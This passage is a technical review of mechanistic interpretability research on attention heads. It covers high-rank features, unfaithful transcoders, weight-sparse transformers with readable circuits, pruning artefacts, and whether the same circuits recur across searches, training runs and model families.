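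QK diagonalisation concentrates on the attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues passed a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, then allowed each query feature to interact with only one key feature:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_f q_f(i) k_f(j)

This restriction would make the explanation much shorter than a QK attribution, because each feature would have only one possible match. Some matches were clear and quite abstract, including induction on surnames, compass directions, and syllables in words that start with C or K.

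But the method struggled to reproduce the attention patterns accurately unless it used nearly as many active features as the head had dimensions. Roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for almost all of the reproduction, however many features the researchers provided. When one set of features served all the heads in a layer, many of the other features cancelled each other out, half raising the attention scores and half lowering them. The team suspected that no reasonable number of such simple matches can explain how a head attends, and began to try features with more dimensions.

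### Features with many dimensions

A neuron in InceptionV1 may have many weights, but it reduces its input to one number at each position. One list of weights shows what it responds to, and another shows what it affects. Even a perfectly monosemantic attention head can be more complicated. A head with 128 dimensions can compare 128 query directions with 128 key directions and copy information along another 128. The number of independent directions is called the rank, and features in convolutional networks have a rank of one.

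An induction head needs a high rank because it has to match and copy thousands of different tokens. Breaking it into units that each copy one direction gives units such as "induction for surnames", "induction for abbreviations" and "induction in Italian". Each unit is easy to interpret, but the breakdown no longer shows the single rule that explains them all. Luger and colleagues suspect that succession and copying would each make more sense as a single high-rank feature.

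In their first attempt at the problem, Jermyn and colleagues tried to let training choose the rank. They trained a layer of many heads to imitate the original layer, with a penalty on each head of

( ‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖ )^β, with β between ½ and 1

Here ‖W‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so a matrix with ten singular values of 1 counts as 10. With β = 0.75, two unrelated rules of rank one have a lower penalty in separate heads (1 + 1 = 2) than in one head (4^0.75, about 2.8). But an induction rule that matches along ten directions and copies along ten has a lower penalty in one head, where it is 100^0.75, or about 32. Splitting the rule into heads of rank one takes 100 heads, one for each combination of a matching and a copying direction, and the total penalty is 100.

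The method worked better in theory than in training. Some heads in the replacement layer seemed to perform induction, and others applied single rules of the "keep … in mind" type, but the results were messy. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training a layer so unlike their usual models, and moved on to simpler experiments.

Jermyn and colleagues found no sign that attentional features come in two kinds, narrow ones that move a single piece of information and broad ones that copy almost anything. They grouped transcoder features that used the same mixture of heads, assuming that a broad feature would appear as a large group, and found a smooth range of group sizes. Features from an autoencoder trained on two layers gave the same result.

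How serious the problem is depends on the ranks of real features. Luger and colleagues think many may need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features. Others may need nearly as many dimensions as the head has. Nobody has yet fully described one of these high-rank features. The answer-selection head is a candidate, but the researchers say they are "nowhere near" a complete description of it.

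### Replacements that compute the answer differently

A sparse autoencoder only describes activations, but a transcoder or a replacement attention layer performs a computation of its own. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and likewise a replacement can produce the right output in a way the model does not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

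yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this method almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When it made up just 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This gives the right answer with one active feature instead of three, so the pressure for sparsity favors it, even though the original network has no feature for p.

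Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. At p, the memorised feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. If the second input falls to 0.9, the original network lowers only its second output, but the memorised feature lowers all three to 0.9. Someone who read the transcoder's circuit would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the second input.

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference by also penalising, during training, the gap between how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in the input. In the toy problem, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, because superposition makes outputs respond to irrelevant inputs. Replacing only one layer at a time also limits how far the two computations can diverge, since the transcoder has to match the model again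 after every step.

A multi-token transcoder uses the model's own attention patterns, so it cannot invent them, but it does not explain them either. Low-Rank Sparse Attention explains more by learning new queries and keys, but it risks inventing patterns because its training rewards only a matching output. He and colleagues tried keeping the original queries and keys fixed, which left 12.4 per cent of the output's variance unexplained, compared with 11.3 per cent when the method learned its own from random starting values. The learned queries and keys fit slightly better, but this does not show that the units' attention has the same causes as that of the original heads.

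A close match to the model's output can also be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the replacement models behind attribution graphs reproduce the original model's output exactly on a given prompt because error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders approximated the outputs of MLP layers about as well as some sparse versions built from the original neurons. But when transcoders replaced the MLPs in the whole model, its predictions diverged much further from the original's than they did with those sparse versions.

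The parameter pieces in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoid part of this problem because they add up, with a small remainder, to the model's weights. The standard test of such pieces removes every one that seems unnecessary for an input and checks whether the output stays the same. This test would miss two important pieces that cancel each other out, because removing both changes nothing. The researchers also used a stricter test, which searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove, in whole or in part.

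The decomposition withstood only a limited search. After 20 steps of the search, the predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, and the generated text was still not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, so some of the pieces the method had classed as unnecessary mattered a great deal in combination. The researchers add that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

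## Transformers trained to have readable circuits

Researchers can train a transformer so that its own weights and channels are easier to read, rather than searching an already trained model for better units, as the methods in the previous section do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero.

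### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron reads from all the coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream. When weights are sparse, each neuron reads from only a few channels and can't easily use a feature spread over hundreds of them, which pushes the model to store each feature in one or a few channels. Sparse weights also give the residual stream natural axes, because rotating it would destroy the pattern of zeros in the weights.

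Gao and colleagues trained small models, most with eight layers, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or one residual channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight. This is much closer to the definition used for InceptionV1 than a circuit of whole heads is. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers trained an on-off switch for each node to minimise

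task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

where λ sets the price of a node. A node that is off takes its average value over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token.

On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Counting edges favours the sparse model, because it has few edges anywhere. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) showed how misleading this can be. When 70 or 90 per cent of the weights were removed from a trained vision transformer, its circuits for image categories had about a third or a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes.

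In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment on simple English stories and counted nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and on the third only some of them did, so the advantage in language models is not only a result of how circuit size is counted. Zhang removed weights from a finished model, whereas these models were trained to be sparse, which may explain the different results.

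Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Making the weights sparser also makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

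### Closing a quotation

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this with 12 nodes and 9 edges, which works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
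3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the sign of the result determines which closing mark the model predicts.

With D for the first signal, T for the second and q for the constant query, the head computes

output = Σⱼ aⱼTⱼ, where aⱼ is the attention weight that results from the score qDⱼ

If qD is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions, the opening mark gets a weight of 0.94. The output is then 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one.

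The head uses only one query-key channel and one value channel here, so it has a rank of one, like a feature in a convolutional network. To check that the query is constant, the researchers fixed it at one value on all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

This circuit is easier to read than the curve circuit in InceptionV1, because a person can check all nine weights that connect the opening mark to the prediction, whereas Olah's team set aside many small weights. But it does less. It chooses between two closing marks and does not determine when the string ends, while the curve detectors respond to shapes in any photograph. The curve circuit also formed in an ordinary network that was not trained to be readable.

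### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal that is active at every opening bracket. It writes this average to a single residual channel as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. A later head uses the estimate in its query and becomes active only if the estimate is high enough.

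Because the circuit averages over tokens, it should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These are good tests because the researchers predicted both errors from the circuit before looking for them.

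The explanation of the bracket circuit is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out some apparently redundant parts, which have 1,217 more edges, and rescaled two channels to compensate.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

Drori found that searching for a small circuit can produce one that the model does not use. In one test, the pruned model had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a pattern that makes no sense in English. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

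Another pruned circuit left out an attention pattern. In the full model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were active almost only on names, but it had lost the step that most clearly distinguishes attention from convolution.

Some circuits also failed on new prompts. The training prompts named a man and a woman, and the correct pronoun referred to the first person. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender, but this always fails when both people have the same gender. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that failed this way, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts.

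Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The criticism also applies less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set the pruned nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values and checked three circuits by hand. Gao and colleagues still concede that using average values is an imperfect test and that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

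### Making attention sparse after training

Draye and colleagues reduced the number of attention connections in existing models instead of the number of weights. They added a gate to every connection:

output(i) = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value at position j, and gᵢⱼ is 1 with a probability that depends on the match between query and key, and 0 otherwise. Further training minimised the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent.

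The sparse models' circuits were also smaller. Accounting for 90 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a sequence took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one, and those 9 had cleaner induction patterns. On other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

This method takes far less compute than training a weight-sparse model from scratch, but it simplifies only the attention patterns. The query, key and value matrices stay dense, so a reader still needs a tool such as a transcoder to find out what information a connection carries. The GPT-2 experiment also used sequences of only 64 tokens, so it provides little evidence about long-range heads.

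Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, applied a similar idea to one behaviour at a time. The procedure removes the least important connections between components, trains a small set of added weights to restore the original predictions, and repeats. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, this gave a smaller circuit than a standard search of the unchanged model. For the name-completion task, it left 24 heads, 17 of which had roles documented in earlier research. A comparable search without retraining needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role. Senthil Kumar describes the result as a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it, because the training may have moved some of the computation elsewhere in the model.

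### From readable models to ordinary ones

A readable circuit found in a specially trained model may not exist in an ordinary one. For example, sparse weights discourage superposition, so a dense model could solve the same task with a method that a sparse model cannot use.

Gao and colleagues reply that it "seems plausible" that sparse and dense models share circuit motifs. If so, researchers could use sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones. As preliminary evidence, they report that tokens that are hard for sparse models tend to be hard for dense models too, and that the correlation is about as high as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. Long nested lists also cause errors in both sparse models and dense models of similar ability. But this evidence concerns only behaviour, and two models can fail on the same text for different reasons.

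A more direct test used bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from "double" to "single", translated the change through a bridge, and added it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

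The dense model therefore represents the type of quotation mark along a direction that affects its answer. This does not show that its heads use the same algorithm as the sparse model's. Some of the agreement between the two models also comes from training the sparse model to match the dense one.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared their circuits. Even when only 75 per cent of the sparse version's weights were zero, the connections in the two circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The sets of important heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but this overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The two models could still run the same algorithm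 in different places, but these results provide no evidence that they do.

One could avoid the problem by starting with the ordinary model's weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B reads from a few channels and writes to a few. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way gave a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as that of a model trained from scratch with equally sparse weights, and used less than 1 per cent as much text. In one head, removing a single query unit changed an attention weight by 0.78. However, the retraining again produces a somewhat different model, and GPT-2's channels have no natural meaning, so a unit with few connections may still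 be hard to interpret.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model with only eight neurons active at a time in each MLP layer, then trained a dense MLP to imitate one of those layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. This illustrates how readable units could be hidden in an ordinary model, but the experiment did not include attention heads, and a dense layer trained to copy a sparse one may not resemble a layer trained normally.

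### Weight-sparse circuits and the five tests

There is mixed evidence that the channels in these circuits are meaningful on ordinary data. Across all the training text, the channel the quotation head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but Gao and colleagues picked it as an especially clear example.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines a broader sample of nonzero MLP weights. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and checked whether this restored the model's predictions on new text. Rules passed this test reliably for 15 per cent of the weights in the OpenAI model, compared with 0.4 per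 cent in the dense model Pythia-70M. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the sample did not include attention weights.

The quotation circuit has more readable weights than any attention circuit in an ordinary large model. Interventions also support it, since removing the nodes of these circuits severely damages performance on their tasks. However, Drori's results mean that each new circuit needs its own checks.

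In the simplest circuits, later components clearly use the output of earlier ones. A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. An early head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type, and a later head matches the name and copies the type to the end of the text. This is the same kind of key composition as in an induction circuit, although Gao and colleagues are less sure of the details.

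Recurrence has the least support. One of the sparse models trained with bridges formed a similar quotation circuit, but nobody has traced the same circuit, weight by weight, in a dense model.

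## Whether the same circuit is found again

Researchers often speak of "the" induction circuit or "the" name-completion circuit, but many circuit searches are done only once, on one model. If a second search of the same model finds a different circuit, the search method may be unreliable, or the model may have several ways to do the task. If a second model contains a different circuit, the original circuit may be an accident of how the first model was trained.

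### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for a circuit leave only one acceptable explanation. They trained networks small enough to check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

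They ran every possible part of this network with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "A or B", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

A circuit can have several interpretations because activations are numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "on". Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if the threshold is 0.3, but "A and B" if it is 0.7. Each choice changes what the later neurons must be computing, so the number of interpretations multiplies with each layer.

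Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. Changing the matched activations always had the effect expected from the algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

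These networks contain no attention heads, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is very little evidence to test an explanation against. The varied text that a language model processes could rule out many rival explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger network trained on a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

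### Looking for rival circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a search can look for rivals on purpose. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They trained an on-off switch for each of the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's components, and set the connections that were off to zero. After finding one circuit, R, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

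penalty = (λ / N) Σ pₑ, summed over every connection e in R

where pₑ is the probability that connection e is on, N is the number of connections in the model and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks or groups of tasks, mostly about grammar, two accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

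The researchers then ran the search 20 times. The circuits were 99.6 per cent accurate on average and together used 7,382 connections, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points produced circuits with 20 connections in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that a behaviour has many mechanisms that work equally well, rather than a single one.

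Their results don't fully support this. Random sets of this size would almost never share even one connection across 20 runs, but these circuits shared 11, and those 11 alone were more than 90 per cent accurate. The circuits therefore have a common core, at least by the researchers' standard, which was only that the right name should score higher than the wrong one.

That standard is easy to meet. The researchers cut the 11 connections to three, and the circuit was still 86.7 per cent accurate. The three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally makes the correct answer less likely.

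Its weights suggest how it can help here. The circuit includes no connection to the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to every token. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which has 14 tokens, "John" gets two fourteenths of the attention and "Mary" gets one. The head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so it lowers the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", which favors "Mary". If this is right, the circuit counts names without moving any. Because the head lowers both names' scores, it doesn't help the model predict "Mary" over a word that isn't in the sentence.

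The three connections seem to matter in the full model, though how is hard to explain. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also argue that even this core is unnecessary. When they banned all three connections, they found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but they found one for each order of the names. However, once the order is fixed, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated. These may therefore be circuits for an easier task.

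Circuits found with a different search method were more alike when they had to meet a stricter standard. The lowest overlap between any two name-completion circuits was 6 per cent when the circuits only had to get the answer right, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### How different circuits can be parts of one mechanism

A model's prediction depends on a sum of many contributions, and different sets of contributions can have nearly the same total. Suppose ten connections each raise the correct name's lead by 1, and a lead of 3 is enough. Any three of them form a perfect circuit, so there are 120 such circuits, and many pairs of them share no connections. In the intact model all ten contribute, so each circuit is a fragment of the same computation. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the contributions differ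 in size. The number of possible sets grows so fast that some of them must have nearly equal sums.

The order of a search can also affect which fragment it returns. If two connections carry the same signal, a search that removes connections one at a time will drop whichever it tests first and keep the other, which is then essential. Chen and colleagues found this effect in ACDC, a widely used search of this type, when they changed only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 connections on average, of which 174 appeared in every run.

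In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences in structure reflect differences in computation. In their copying task, the model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and has to predict the sixth. The rule is always the same, but the researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

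Even two circuits for words in the same frequency band differed a great deal. In the largest model, they shared on average only 38 per cent of their combined connections. This makes it less clear that the models had separate circuits for rare and common words, although circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models.

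To test for specialisation, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions. They added those found for only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. Their measure of transfer is

transfer = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73 points on other words, so transfer was 97 per cent. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. Transfer ranged from 81 to 97 per cent across the five models, so connections that looked specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words.

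The connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly in every model above 70 million parameters. Most heads that attend like induction heads were in the part shared by all conditions, and their weights composed more strongly with previous-token heads than the weights of other heads in the same layers did. This is good evidence that the 75 circuits are mostly different samples of the familiar induction mechanism.

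Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked whether transfer would be low between two mechanisms known to differ. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, removing attention heads impaired only copying, and removing MLPs impaired only answering from memory. When the researchers applied their method to these models, transfer between the two mechanisms was about zero.

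In a second experiment on the Pythia models, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted vector at least 94 per cent of the time, even when the prompts used words from different bands. This worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have retrieved the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models store the retrieved word in the same way, but does not show whether they retrieved it in the same way.

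The result also held for a grammar task, in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are". But both tasks are simple, and the method cannot distinguish between features inside a head or between the positions where a connection is active. The researchers do not rule out that a model has several independent routes to the same answer.

Their work also shows that a circuit made of whole heads can score well because of connections that nobody has identified as part of it. Evaluations of such circuits usually keep every outgoing connection of each included component, even those the search did not select. In the largest Pythia model, scoring the shared core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only its selected connections.

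### Matching heads across training runs

The simplest test of whether circuits recur is to train the same design again from different random numbers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 variants of a GPT-style model with up to 12 layers. They trained most variants 50 times and the largest, which used the GPT-2 small design, five times.

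Heads have no fixed order within a layer, so head 3 in one run may correspond to head 7 in another. For each head h, the researchers therefore looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the results:

stability(h) = average over other runs of maxₖ s(h, k)

where s(h, k) is the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of heads h and k, averaged over 100 prompts. If the best match scores 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in another, the head's stability is 0.7.

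In a model with eight layers, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The dip was larger in deeper models. Heads also matched less well on longer prompts. In the later layers, the less stable heads had a weak tendency to matter more to the model's predictions.

Attention weights are never negative, so even quite different patterns have some similarity, and a stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of the head is the same. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over four positions has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a head that attends to only one of them. The dip in the middle layers may also partly reflect how varied their heads are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more, which gives each head more chances of a close match in another run.

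Adding weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text. So some of the variation depends on how the models are trained and is not inherent to attention.

The researchers also found that the residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were. This would fit evidence that name-completion circuits in different models exchange similar information through different heads. But they used a different kind of score for the residual stream, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They also compared heads only by where they attend. Two heads could have identical attention patterns but copy different things, and the same circuit could appear in different runs even if its work is divided differently among the heads.

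### Three ways to follow a chain

Tracing the whole circuit in each model gives a more definite answer, but researchers have rarely done it. Muşat (2024) did so in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, for a task that extends induction to several steps. In "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", for example, the model has to follow three links to reach the answer.

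Muşat trained three transformers of the same design on an abstract version of this task, in which random vectors replace the letters and numbers. Each had 12 layers with one head per layer, so each head had only one counterpart in the same layer of another model. All three learned the task almost perfectly, and each used only four of its heads.

In every model, the first useful head linked the two items in each pair, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head. The rest of the circuit varied greatly between models. The task allows this because the links can be joined in more than one order. A model could go from c to b, then to a, and then to 3, or it could first work out that b is 3 and then use that result for c.

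To check each circuit, Muşat replaced the attention patterns with artificial ones. The useful heads could attend only to the positions that the explanation required, and the other heads got a fixed pattern that carried no information about the task. The models still performed well. Removing any further link greatly increased the error, except in the first useful head, where the increase was smaller.

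These are the clearest examples of models that do the same task with different circuits, because the checks covered the whole attention computation instead of just a measured effect. However, the sample is only three small models with an unusual design. None of them learned the smallest solution, which needs three heads, so the spare layers may have made it easier for training to produce different circuits.

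### Comparing numbers in three model families

Models from different companies differ in much more than their random starting points. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six were at least 98 per cent accurate.

The researchers swapped the two numbers to make a second prompt with the opposite answer, then patched one head at a time from one run into the other. A score of 1 means that patching the head fully restores the original preference for "Yes" or "No". The two highest-scoring heads in each model had these scores:

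| Model | Top head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the four Qwen models, one or two heads in the middle or later layers seemed to write the answer into the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, head 20.12 feeds heads 24.5 and 24.7, which feed MLP neurons that promote "Yes" and "No" respectively. In Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 similarly feeds two heads in layer 17, but more heads contribute to its neurons.

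Bhardia and colleagues did not find this circuit in Llama or Gemma and suggest that these models spread the computation over many heads. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, where the top head stands out from the second more clearly than in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers also looked at where in each model the answer appears, by plotting the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" formed separate groups only after the layer with the important heads. In Llama and Gemma, the groups separated earlier, so the top heads there may only pass on an answer that the model has already computed. But the plot would miss an answer stored along a direction in which the vectors vary little. The researchers also didn't trace connections between heads in Llama or Gemma. They have therefore shown that roughly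 the same circuit recurs within the Qwen family, but they haven't identified a different circuit in the other two.

### Grouped attention, or something else

Venkatesh (2026) proposes in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layer determines how concentrated a circuit is. Grouped query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has 12 query heads and two key-value heads, so six query heads share each key-value head.

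The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until 80 per cent of the performance was gone. The two larger models in each family gave these counts:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
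| Induction | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts known to that model | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts known to the whole family | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh summarises this as one or two heads under grouped attention and tens to hundreds under standard attention. The counts are less clear-cut than that, since the Pythia models needed only two to five heads for name completion and two of the Qwen models needed six for induction. The results for the smallest Qwen model are also inconsistent, with its fact-recall circuit taking one ablation to break in one place and eight in another.

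A more serious problem is that "head" refers to different units in the two families. According to Venkatesh, ablating one key-value head disrupts all the query heads that share it. Pythia-1.4B has 384 separate heads, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 key-value heads. If each ablation in Qwen removes one of these, six ablations remove 11 per cent of them, while 22 ablations in Pythia remove 6 per cent of its heads. By that measure, the induction circuit is less concentrated in Qwen. The difference in fact recall remains, since one of 56 is a much smaller share than 36 or 50 of 384.

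The location of the Qwen heads also raises doubts, because in the two larger Qwen models the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing a key-value head there takes away a quarter or half of that layer's attention, which could disrupt all later layers. Venkatesh showed that removing heads in other layers did no such damage, but a better control would measure how much the same ablation harms the model's performance on unrelated text. General damage could also explain why the same Qwen heads mattered for easy and hard facts, while the important heads in Pythia changed.

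Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Within each layer, Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, while Qwen2.5 runs attention first and then passes the result to the MLP. The prompts also differed, with the Pythia models completing a sentence about each fact and the Qwen models answering a question. The set of facts that every model in a family could recall was different too, with 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen.

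Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped query attention, yet Bhardia and colleagues found no dominant head for comparing numbers in Gemma. They used a different task and intervention, so their result doesn't refute the proposal, but it suggests that grouping alone may not be enough. Venkatesh notes that a proper test would require training matched models with and without grouped attention.

The evidence on model size is mixed too. In Pythia, breaking induction required disabling slightly more heads at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections common to all five conditions fell from 74 per cent of a circuit in the smallest Pythia model to 27 per cent in the largest, although the remaining connections transferred better. Larger models may therefore contain more equivalent routes that a search could find, without using more mechanisms.

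### The same questions for convolutional networks

Curve detectors appeared in several image networks with different designs, but Olah and colleagues had not compared the weights that build them. A study like Muşat's would retrain InceptionV1 several times and trace the curve circuit in each copy. The circuits might or might not match, because networks could combine short edges into curves through different intermediate features and still produce the same detectors.

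For curve circuits, Olah's team read the weights between chosen neurons instead of searching for a small set of connections. Those weights are the same for every researcher, so the result doesn't depend on search order. It can still depend on which features are chosen and which small weights are ignored. In Gorton's later work, the features changed with the settings of the autoencoder.

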